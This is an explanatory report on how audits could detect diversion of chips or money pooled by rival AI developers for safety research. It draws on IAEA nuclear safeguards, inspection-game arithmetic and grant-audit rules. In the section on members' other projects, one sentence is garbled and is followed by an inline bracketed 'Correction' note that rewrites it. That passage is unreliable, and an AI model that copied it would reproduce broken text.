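# Whether independent audits can detect diversion of compute or funding pooled among AI developers

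## What is pooled, what counts as diversion, and what an audit checks

In a resource pool, several AI developers commit computing power or money to an agreed purpose, such as research to make AI systems safer. They may hold the resources jointly, or each may keep its own share under a common rule. Either way, each member has a reason to monitor the others, because the chips and money meant for safety research could also be used to build a better product. Diversion is the use of pooled resources for a purpose the agreement does not allow, and an audit is the obvious way to look for it.

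As of October 2026, there is no known public audit of a pool shared by rival AI developers, though one could exist under a confidentiality clause, or a longer search might find one. Nobody can yet estimate from experience how often such an audit would catch a cheating member. The evidence is mostly by analogy with nuclear safeguards and research funding, which have long audit records, and with newer work on inspecting data centres and AI companies.

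### Compute, and why rivals might share it

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat compute, short for computing power, as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. It comes from AI chips, which are high-end processors for data centres. Developers link thousands of these chips into clusters that work as a single system. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power, and computing power is easy to measure and report. An owner can also physically keep others away from a chip, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and leave the original in place.

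The usual unit for sharing compute is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip available for one hour. Unlike money, chip-hours cannot be saved. If a chip sat idle or worked on the wrong thing for an hour, an auditor cannot discover this later by counting the chips, because they will all still be there. Only records or measurements made at the time can show what happened.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead worries that competition pushes leading developers to skimp on safety, and he lists shared compute for safety work among the ways they could resist that pressure together. He gives three reasons for sharing it: it would allow faster and more intensive safety testing, help smaller laboratories, and keep safety work from losing out when resources run short. The last of these is also the reason to expect diversion. If chips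 are scarce enough to squeeze out safety research inside a company, that company would presumably be tempted to divert chips it had promised to a pool.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to pooling, or at least developers fear that it is. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead thinks courts would perhaps uphold most safety collaborations after weighing benefits against harms, but the uncertainty may deter companies anyway. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed in September 2026 that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver for coordination on safety, and he said the companies did not need one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the three companies' plan,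 who said they hope to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027. The plan suggests that these rivals are willing to build institutions together, although a standards body is not a resource pool.

### Three kinds of pool

The members of a pool can own a cluster jointly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues published through Oxford's AI governance programme, is the most detailed recent proposal, though it is for states rather than companies. They want mid-sized economies to build advanced models together. They argue that, unlike the cost of running a model, the cost of training one does not grow with the number of users, so a group can afford training that no single member could. They project that the cost of hardware for a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20.6 billion in 2028, but warn that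 such figures are unreliable. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, with further compute spread across countries. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, roughly as states contribute to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would get access in proportion to what they contributed.

The blueprint proposes oversight by the member states but sets no terms for auditing who uses the machines. It also has a different purpose, which is to build more capable models. Sastry and colleagues come closer with a "CERN for AI Safety", a publicly funded project to understand and control AI systems, but they offer it as one option among several and do not work out its governance.

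A pool can also consist of promises, in which each member keeps its chips and sets aside a share of their time. Something like this appeared on 8 October 2026, when eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, so direct rivals are contributing to one purpose. The purpose is science in general, and the beneficiaries are federal agencies and their research partners, not the contributors. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for safety research did have the right purpose, but only one company made it.)

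The Genesis pledges also show how vague a promised share can be. They are sums of money, and the number of chip-hours a dollar of computing credit buys depends on the provider's price. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* adds that it is unclear how the companies will set the capacity aside while paying customers compete for it. An auditor could not test such a promise until somebody had converted it into a number of chips for a number of hours by a set date. RAISE, a European counterpart, accepts computing capacity among other gifts, and its first contributors include Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, the programme will have an annual review, and pledges and progress will be presented at a summit. This process would rely on self-reporting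 if the contributors supplied the figures themselves.

In the simplest arrangement, members pay into a joint fund, and an administrator spends the money or awards it as grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has such a fund, called the AI Safety Fund, for independent research. Felstead lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

None of these cases combines rival developers, shared compute and a safety purpose, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose three developers share 10,000 AI chips, all for safety research. In a 30-day month, the chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days). The developers also pay a combined $100 million a year into a fund for the same purpose. The cluster would be large for a research project but not extraordinary, since Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 chips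 according to the blueprint.

### Four kinds of diversion

A member of this pool could fail the others in four ways, and an auditor would need a different question for each.

| Kind of diversion | What happens | Example | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Chips or money physically or legally leave the pool | A member moves 200 pooled chips into its own data centre | Is everything still there? |
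| Undeclared use | Pooled chips do work that appears in no record given to the auditor | A member trains a product model overnight and leaves the job out of the log | Does the recorded use add up to the capacity? |
| Mislabelled use | The member declares the work but describes it as something it is not | A member logs a run to improve a coding model as a safety test | Was each declared job the real one? |
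| Displacement | A member honours its contribution but cuts its own spending on the same purpose | A member pays $30 million into the fund and cuts its own safety budget from $50 million to $20 million | Does the work serve the agreed purpose? |

Displacement fits the word "diversion" awkwardly, because all the pooled chips and money are used as agreed. An agreement that doesn't cover members' other spending wouldn't forbid it. It is on the list because it can leave the other members with a new partner but no additional research. In the example, the member spent $50 million on safety before the pool existed and spends the same amount now.

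The last question also matches the displacement row only loosely. An auditor who asks only about work inside the pool will find that all of it serves the agreed purpose. To notice displacement, the auditor must examine the member's whole budget and know what the member would have spent without the pool. No ledger contains that figure. Past spending can stand in for it, but safety budgets might have risen or fallen anyway for other reasons.

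### What each question requires

An audit's most familiar task is counting the pooled resources. Auditors match the cluster's chips to a list of serial numbers, and the fund's bank balances to its receipts and payments. The task is harder when members keep their own machines, because a promised share may not be tied to specific chips. If a developer owes the pool 3,000 chips' worth of time from a much larger fleet, an inspector can count the whole fleet and still not know whether the pool received that time.

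To check recorded use, an auditor adds up the logged chip-hours and compares the total with the cluster's capacity. Suppose the logs of the 10,000-chip cluster show 6.5 million chip-hours of declared jobs in a month, and 0.5 million of idle time and repairs. Capacity is 7.2 million, so 0.2 million chip-hours are unexplained, equal to about 278 chips running all month. This is the accounting gap, the difference between the amount expected from the records and the amount an auditor measures. Nuclear inspectors call it material unaccounted for. The check is weak if every number in it comes from the member under audit. For government oversight of large data centres, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes regular usage reports, later joined by physical inspections whose findings should match the reports. He is concerned with a company hiding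 a large training run from a regulator, but the same comparison would work for a pool.

Even a perfect tally doesn't show what the jobs were. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing else about the computation. This protects commercial secrets, but a safety test and a product run would look alike if the member had declared both. To check that the declared job is the one that ran, the auditor needs some access to the work itself. One option is re-execution, which means running a sampled piece of the declared computation again on trusted machines to see whether it gives the declared result.

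Purpose is harder still to verify, because an accurate description of a job does not establish what the job was for. Felstead's list of useful collaborations includes building models jointly for safety evaluation, and training such a model would use the chips in much the same way as training a product. Many people would consider reliability part of safety, but the blueprint treats it as a market in which its members could beat their competitors. A project to make models more reliable could therefore be both honest safety research and a commercial advantage. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote on hardware controls that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI". Somebody has to read the research plan and judge it, and the agreement has to specify in advance how to treat work that serves both purposes.

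Sastry and colleagues do offer one consideration that might ease the problem of what members do elsewhere. The more each participant puts into a joint project, they argue, the less likely it is that one of them is hiding another project of similar size. For a pool of 10,000 chips I would expect little comfort from this, if the pronoun may be forgiven to no one: 

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and breaks the third-person rule. The paragraph beginning "Sastry and colleagues do offer" should be replaced by the one below, and the section continues from there.]

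Sastry and colleagues argue that the more each participant puts into a joint project, the less likely it is that one of them is hiding another project of similar size. A pool of 10,000 chips is too small for this to give much reassurance about members' other projects. Abecassis and colleagues put US AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the pooled chips were H100s, they would be about 1% of that total, and a large developer could match the pool many times over from its own stock.

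### How to judge an audit

Detection probability is the chance that an audit detects a diversion of a stated size within a stated time, and it means little unless both are given. A diversion of 72,000 chip-hours, 1% of the example pool's month, could be 100 chips diverted all month or the entire cluster diverted for a little over seven hours. A monthly total, a walk through the building and a spot check at a random hour would each have a different chance of detecting it, so a single figure for the whole audit would hide those differences.

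A false alarm is an audit result that indicates diversion when none occurred. Chips break, jobs crash and clerks mistype, so even an honest member will have some chip-hours it can't account for. If ordinary faults left up to 3% of chip-hours unexplained, an auditor who set the alarm threshold at 1% would often accuse innocent members, while one who set it at 5% would miss a steady diversion of 100 chips. A false alarm could do harm among rivals, because the accused member may have to open confidential work to clear itself, or may leave.

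An independent audit is a check by a party whose appointment, pay and access do not depend on the audited member. Felstead discusses a partial model, the "mutual auditor" proposed earlier by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each developer signs a separate agreement with one outside body. That body would test models for dangerous capabilities, not track pooled resources, but the same structure could be used for tracking. Felstead also warns that rivals who exchange release dates or pricing plans risk enabling collusion. Detailed job records could reveal these, so it is probably safer for an outsider to hold them than for the other members to. However, an auditor that does not depend on any single member can still depend on all three as a group. If they hire it jointly and a finding would embarrass them all, it has a reason to be lenient.

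An unannounced inspection is a visit or data request whose timing the audited party cannot predict. Surprise helps more when the evidence can change quickly. It matters more for detecting undeclared use than removal, because a job can stop in seconds, while moving hundreds of chips back into a building takes planning. It does very little to detect displacement, because the evidence is in annual budgets, which will look the same whenever the auditor arrives.

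## How nuclear safeguards detect missing material

Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants have worked for decades on a problem much like detecting diversion from the pool. A government declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds for peaceful use. Other governments fear that some of it will end up in weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check the declaration without exposing the plant's commercial secrets. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

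In these states, the agency's definition of diversion includes the removal of material "for purposes unknown" as well as removal for weapons, so an inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to prove that anyone built a bomb with it. A pool agreement could include a similar clause, which would spare its auditor from proving that missing chip-hours had trained a product.

### How much matters, and how soon

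The International Atomic Energy Agency sets goals for how much missing material it should be able to detect and how quickly. The amount is based on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The deadlines are based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would take to turn the material into metal bomb components if everything else were ready.

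| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
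| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. The agency may set longer goals for states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. Even the standard goals are loose for metal, since a state could finish the components in ten days and the monthly check might come nearly three weeks later. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors somewhat more time.

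A pool would also need both numbers, but its members would have to negotiate them because physics would not determine them. They might decide that diverting 1% of a month's capacity is too much, and require the auditor to report a diversion before a member could release anything trained with those chip-hours.

### Declaring, measuring and sealing

The plant's operator does the first round of accounting. It divides the plant into areas, records what each one holds, and measures whatever crosses a boundary. Periodically, usually once a year at a large plant, it stops to measure everything on hand. The accounting gap for the period is then:

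gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,960 kg and ends with 525 kg. That leaves 15 kg unaccounted for, nearly two significant quantities.

Whether 15 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. If a store holds only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, and any other figure means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. A plant that processes liquids and powders will almost always have a gap, because material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. Chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, but chip-hours are more like powder because some are lost to crashes and repairs.

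The gap is also meaningless if the operator calculates one of its terms from the others. If a plant doesn't measure its waste and assumes that any missing material went there, its books will always balance. A computing pool could make the same mistake by recording any capacity not accounted for in its job logs as idle time.

The agency's inspectors independently check the operator's figures by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports to the agency, counting items, and measuring some of them with their own instruments. If someone diverts material without changing the records, the accounts will show a gap, which may be mistaken for measurement error. Falsifying the records can hide the gap, but some containers will then hold less than recorded, and inspectors can discover this only by measuring them. The agency therefore needs a rule for sampling containers and a statistical test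 for the gap.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspector closed it. Some seals contain a circuit that logs each opening, while others have unique markings for an inspector to check later. If the seal, the container and the fastening are all intact, the inspector may not need to measure the contents again. A broken seal does not prove that material is missing, because people also break seals by accident and in emergencies, so the agency measures the material to find out.

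### How many containers to measure

A store might hold 200 containers, each declared to contain 0.8 kg of plutonium. A diverter would have to empty ten of them to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors measure a random sample of the containers, and they miss the diversion only if the sample includes none of the ten empty ones.

Let N be the number of containers, r the number a diverter must falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and n the number inspectors measure. Any one falsified container escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does escape, the next has a slightly lower chance, because one of the unmeasured places is already taken. The probability that all r escape is therefore a little below (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this expression equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives the sample size:

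(1 − n/N)^r = b

1 − n/N = b^(1/r)

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

With N = 200, r = 10 and b = 0.1, the tenth root of b is about 0.794, so n = 200 × (1 − 0.794) ≈ 41.1. Inspectors round up and measure 42 containers. The exact chance of missing all ten is then 8.9%, slightly below the 10% they accepted.

This is the formula in the IAEA's glossary, written with different symbols. The agency commonly chooses a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which in this store would mean measuring 5, 14 or 42 containers. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% would therefore triple the number of containers to measure.

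A small sample is enough here because the diverter has to falsify ten containers. If each container held 8 kg, the diverter would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of finding it. Similarly, if a pool declared 200 computing jobs of equal size, an auditor who rechecked 42 would probably catch a member who had mislabelled ten, but would have only a 21% chance of catching a member who had mislabelled one.

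The rule also assumes that a measurement always exposes a falsified container. If the instrument detected only half of them, measuring 42 containers would reveal the diversion about two-thirds of the time, not 91%. Smaller shortfalls in each container are harder to detect. A loss of 5% from every container would also add up to 8 kg, and any sample would include affected containers, but a crude instrument would miss the loss in all of them. Inspectors therefore divide their sample between quick, rough measurements and slower, precise ones.

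### How large a loss the accounts can reveal

The test for the accounting gap has to separate a real loss from measurement error. Suppose that when nothing is missing, the gap varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard error of σ. An alarm set at 1.645σ will go off by chance in 5% of honest periods. Now suppose someone removes an amount x. The curve keeps its shape but moves to centre on x. For the gap to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, x has to be another 1.645σ above it. The smallest loss that the test can reliably detect is therefore:

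x = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

If a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% error in its annual balance, σ is 80 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

The annual balance does worse on a diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of material, which it can barely detect. If someone removed 8 kg from this plant over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had removed anything.

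Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known version of this calculation in 1990. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Miller applied the same 1% error and factor of 3.29 to the large reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan and arrived at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. His figure is lower than the 263 kg above because it corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

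Lyman noted in 2005 that the 1% expected error was the same in the agency's 2001 figures as in Miller's paper, and it remains in the 2022 glossary. It is a standard the agency set in the 1970s from operating experience, not a measurement of any particular plant, so a well-run plant may do better. For other materials, the expected error ranges from 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants to 25% for stored waste.

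The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), which announced a University of Texas at Austin study, came to much the same conclusion as Miller, claiming that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project was campaigning against the spread of these plants, and Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's view of nuclear power. It does leave out the seals, cameras and inspectors, which might catch a removal that the annual balance would miss.

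A plant could also balance its material accounts more often. In a week, the same plant handles about 154 kg, so a 1% error is 1.5 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. Miller reached a similar result for a sudden diversion. Lyman objects that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators could not do one weekly. They have to estimate the material inside the equipment while it is running, and these estimates add errors.

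Weekly balances help less if the diverter takes material slowly. A loss of 8 kg spread over a year is only 0.15 kg a week, far below the weekly threshold. Inspectors can add up the weekly gaps, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the errors were independent from week to week, they would partly cancel, and σ for the year would fall from 80 kg to about 11 kg. If they all came from one badly calibrated scale, they would accumulate, and σ would still be 80 kg.

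More tests also mean more false alarms. At 5% per test, a plant with weekly balances and no missing material would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the rate to 1%, a typical value according to the agency's 2022 glossary, raises the smallest detectable loss from 3.29σ to 3.97σ, or from 263 kg to about 318 kg for the annual balance in the example.

### What happened at THORP and Tokai

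A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England accidentally tested material accounting. According to Lyman, a feed pipe broke beside one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material. Over several months, 83.4 cubic metres of solution leaked out, containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The plutonium amounted to nearly 24 significant quantities, and the timeliness goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

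The leak went on for eight months before anyone noticed. In March 2005, the plant's safeguards department found an unusual difference between the amount of material the shipper had declared and the amount the plant had received. It took another month to confirm the leak. Several safety indicators that should have given a warning were not working, so the first sign of trouble came from the accounts. Lyman credits the department for this but is more critical of Euratom, the European body responsible for inspecting the plant. Euratom apparently had its own access to the process data, but he found no indication that it had noticed anything.

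Nobody was hiding the THORP leak or falsifying records, and it happened right next to a measuring tank, at a plant whose operator had claimed in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. A deliberate diversion of the same size would presumably have been harder to find. The accident shows that a loss far larger than the official goal can go unnoticed for most of a year if nobody acts on the data promptly, though one accident is not enough to estimate a detection probability.

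In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than should have arrived in spent fuel. The gap was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg, which is more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

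A separate fuel fabrication plant at Tokai had a gap of about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the powder, and had built a system to measure the residue from outside. That system had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the agency could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused, and the dispute continued until an advocacy group made the gap public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

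Lyman does not report that anyone stole plutonium in either Tokai case. The weakness was that the agency could calculate that the fuel plant's gap was too large but could not make the operator open its equipment. A pool's auditor who finds too many unexplained chip-hours will have the same difficulty unless the agreement already specifies what the member must open to inspection, by when and at whose expense.

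Inspectors can also be less independent in practice than they are formally. At Rokkasho, the agency shares an on-site laboratory with the operator it inspects, which Lyman attributes to cost and convenience. The designers of the plant's safeguards called open cooperation among the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. Lyman concludes that the system would probably fail in the most important case, when the operator does not want to cooperate.

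### When the risk of an audit deters

An audit can deter diversion without catching every case, provided the risk of being caught is high enough. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version for arms control in the 1960s, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir later surveyed the field. A simple version shows what an audit needs to deter diversion.

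Suppose a member would gain g from a diversion that nobody noticed and lose L if an auditor caught it. An audit takes place with probability p, and if it does, it detects the diversion with probability d. The member's chance of being caught is p × d, so its expected payoff from diverting is:

(1 − pd)g − pdL

The payoff is negative, and a member who cares only about the expected payoff will not divert, when:

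pd > g/(g + L)

If the gain is $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, diversion is unprofitable on average only when the chance of being caught exceeds 10/50, or 20%. An audit that detects half of diversions must therefore take place more than 40% of the time. If it detects only 10%, diversion is profitable even when an audit is certain.

More audits can sometimes make up for a weak one. Three audits in the same period, each with an independent 10% chance of detecting diversion, would together have a 27% chance, which is above the threshold. The chances are independent only if the audits fail for separate reasons. Repeating an audit does not help if its method cannot detect the diversion. If an auditor counts chips while the member is mislabelling jobs, d is effectively zero however often the auditor counts.

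The other members could raise the penalty instead. If d is 0.1 and an audit is certain, a penalty above $90 million would deter diversion. But if the audit had a 5% false alarm rate and the penalty were automatic, an honest member would expect to lose $4.5 million every period. That is a good reason to investigate before punishing anyone, although the Tokai disputes suggest how slow an investigation can be.

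If nobody ever seems to divert, the auditor is tempted to save money by skipping audits, which makes diversion attractive again. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, catching a diversion is worth $20 million to the other members, and an audit has a 50% chance of catching a diversion (d = 0.5). If both sides choose freely, they settle into auditing 40% of the time and diverting 10% of the time, because neither can then do better by changing its behaviour. The auditor can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate slightly above 40%, because diversion is then no longer worthwhile. A pool agreement should therefore fix the audit rate and fund the audits in advance, rather than let the auditor decide each year whether to audit.

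These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. A developer's gain from a few weeks of extra compute depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. The IAEA expects better detection to strengthen deterrence but calls it "essentially non-quantifiable". The model is more useful for identifying audits that could not deter diversion than for confirming that an audit would.

### Why surprise matters

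A diverter who knows the inspection dates can work between them. If inspectors come on the first of every month, they cannot catch a two-week diversion that starts on the second and leaves no trace. The remedy is to make the inspection dates unpredictable.

Suppose visits occur at random at an average rate of m per year, so that past visits give no clue about the next one. If a diversion lasts for a time T, the probability that no visit falls within it is e^(−mT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of catching it is therefore at most:

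1 − e^(−mT)

At an average of 12 visits a year, inspectors' chance of detecting a diversion is at most 63% if it lasts a month, 21% if it lasts a week and 3% if it lasts a day. These are upper limits because an inspector can be in the building and still overlook the diversion. To have a 90% chance of arriving during a week-long diversion, inspectors would need to make about 120 visits a year.

With the gain and penalty from the example above, 12 random visits a year would barely deter a week-long diversion, because the 21% chance of being caught is slightly above the 20% threshold. That holds only if every visit made during the diversion detects it. If each had a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance of being caught would fall to about 11%, and the visits would no longer deter the diversion.

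Scheduled visits are better than random ones at catching some diversions. A monthly visit on a fixed date is certain to fall within any diversion that lasts a full month, while random visits at the same average rate would miss 37% of them. It therefore makes sense to combine regular inventories with unpredictable visits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

T is how long the evidence lasts, which may be much longer than the diversion itself. Inspectors at nuclear plants wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories that can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A particle of uranium that is more enriched than the plant declared can remain on a surface long after the operator has returned to normal production. Similarly, a log that the member could not alter would preserve evidence of a computing job that finished in an hour.

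Advance notice limits what inspectors can find, because the operator has time to clear things away before they arrive. Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice.

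The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on unannounced inspections at gas centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it in long chains of machines called cascades. A plant that declares enrichment of 5% or less could secretly use the same machines to produce more highly enriched uranium, much as a pooled cluster could run an undeclared job. The cascade design is also sensitive, so the operator does not want inspectors there all the time. Under an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access, inspectors may enter the cascade area at short notice, but only a limited number of times. They look at the equipment, measure radiation, take swabs and samples, and apply or check seals. Rivals in a computing pool could reach a similar compromise, since occasional surprise visits to a machine room would expose less than having an inspector there permanently.

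At fuel fabrication plants, the agency inspects on random dates at short notice and uses what it calls a mailbox. The operator submits records of its operations to the mailbox almost as they happen, before it knows when the next visit will be. Inspectors can then compare the plant with figures the operator has already committed to. They may also visit several plants at once, so that a state cannot move the same material from one to another and have it counted twice. Simultaneous counts would address the same problem in a pool whose members keep their own chips.

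The agency does not publish how many diversions these visits have caught or prevented, so the case for surprise safeguards visits is based mainly on the arithmetic. Field experiments on other kinds of audit provide better evidence.

### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Every method described so far starts from something the state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The main effort did not use the material they had been checking. According to 2004 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were meant to detect only one route to a bomb, diversion from a declared facility.

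In the earlier example, if ten of the 200 declared containers were empty, inspectors who measured 42 would have had a 91% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. They would have had no chance of finding another container in a building that was not on their list, even with better instruments or more frequent visits to the store.

In 1993, the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2 so that it could check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the changes required new legal powers, which the agency set out in a 1997 model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report much more of their nuclear activity, from uranium mines to research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit suspect sites at short notice and take environmental samples. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* identifies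 the main innovation as greater authority to investigate whether a state has undeclared activities. The Protocol is voluntary, and 144 countries had it in force at the end of 2025.

The comparison with a pool holds only partly here, because Iraq's secret programme violated its obligations wherever it was located, while an AI developer may own any number of chips outside the pool. An auditor can usually ignore those outside chips if the members share one cluster. But if each member has promised a share of its own chips, the auditor needs a complete list of that member's chips to know whether the share is the right size.

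Powerful participants may not agree to such broad scrutiny. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only through voluntary agreements, and the agency selects facilities from lists those states provide. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's conclusion for these five, which covers only material "in selected facilities" and allows for material withdrawn under the agreements. A leading AI developer could similarly let auditors into a few clusters of its choice, and a clean result would then apply only to those clusters.

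Wider access can also reduce the older checks, because once the agency concludes that a state with an Additional Protocol has no undeclared activities, it may do less at some declared plants. In 2005, Lyman warned against letting this weaken basic accounting. He noted that the agency's own head of safeguards had conceded that the Protocol's powers were not enough to ensure inspectors would find every undeclared activity.

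## What financial audits of joint research funds find

At least two funds already pool money from rival AI developers for safety research. Both are smaller than the $100 million-a-year fund in the example. They give the money to outside researchers, so a developer would have trouble getting its contribution back to spend on a product. The more likely problems are that a researcher misspends a grant, or that a developer cuts its own safety budget to cover its contribution. Auditors have long experience with misspent grants but can help much less with budget cuts.

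### The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 and has raised over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 organisations that had received a total of more than $5 million after a competition that drew over 100 proposals.

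An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum, which is the contributors' own industry association, took over managing their pooled money. The fund has no known public audit terms, though the Forum's contracts with grantees may well contain some.

The Alignment Project is larger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new money announced alongside the first 60 awards brought the total to £27 million. The project lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection of projects and that Renaissance Philanthropy was helping to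 administer the grant.

The Institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published its standard grant agreement for the project. The recipient does the work and pays the bills, then claims the money back from DSIT, which can ask for receipts and invoices before it pays. Within six months of the end of its financial year, the recipient must also provide assurance from an independent auditor that the grant was spent on the agreed work. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, may carry out their own audits at any time during the agreement and for seven years afterwards. The recipient must give them reasonable access to documents, premises and staff. The audit clause sets no notice period, so it allows unannounced audits but doesn't require them.

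Some of these terms would also suit a compute pool. The agreement treats any use of the grant outside the agreed purpose as a financial irregularity, so DSIT doesn't have to prove theft. DSIT can also suspend payments on suspicion alone. The nuclear inspectors at Tokai had no power to suspend payments to the operator that refused to cut open its gloveboxes.

The DSIT agreement applies only to projects that DSIT funds. Other backers may set different terms, so a researcher paid with OpenAI's money could face a stricter or looser audit than a colleague in the same programme. The agreement is also a contract with the recipient and places no duty on the developers that contribute, so a developer could halve its own safety team after contributing without breaching the agreement.

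### How an auditor checks a grant

Under the US Single Audit rules, a university, charity or local government that spends at least $1 million of federal awards in a year must have one audit covering all of them. The threshold was $750,000 for financial years that began before October 2024. The auditor tests only some programmes, choosing the larger and riskier ones until they make up at least 40% of the federal money spent, or 20% if the organisation has a good record. The rules don't cover for-profit companies, so a fund that gave money to AI developers would have to write its own audit rules.

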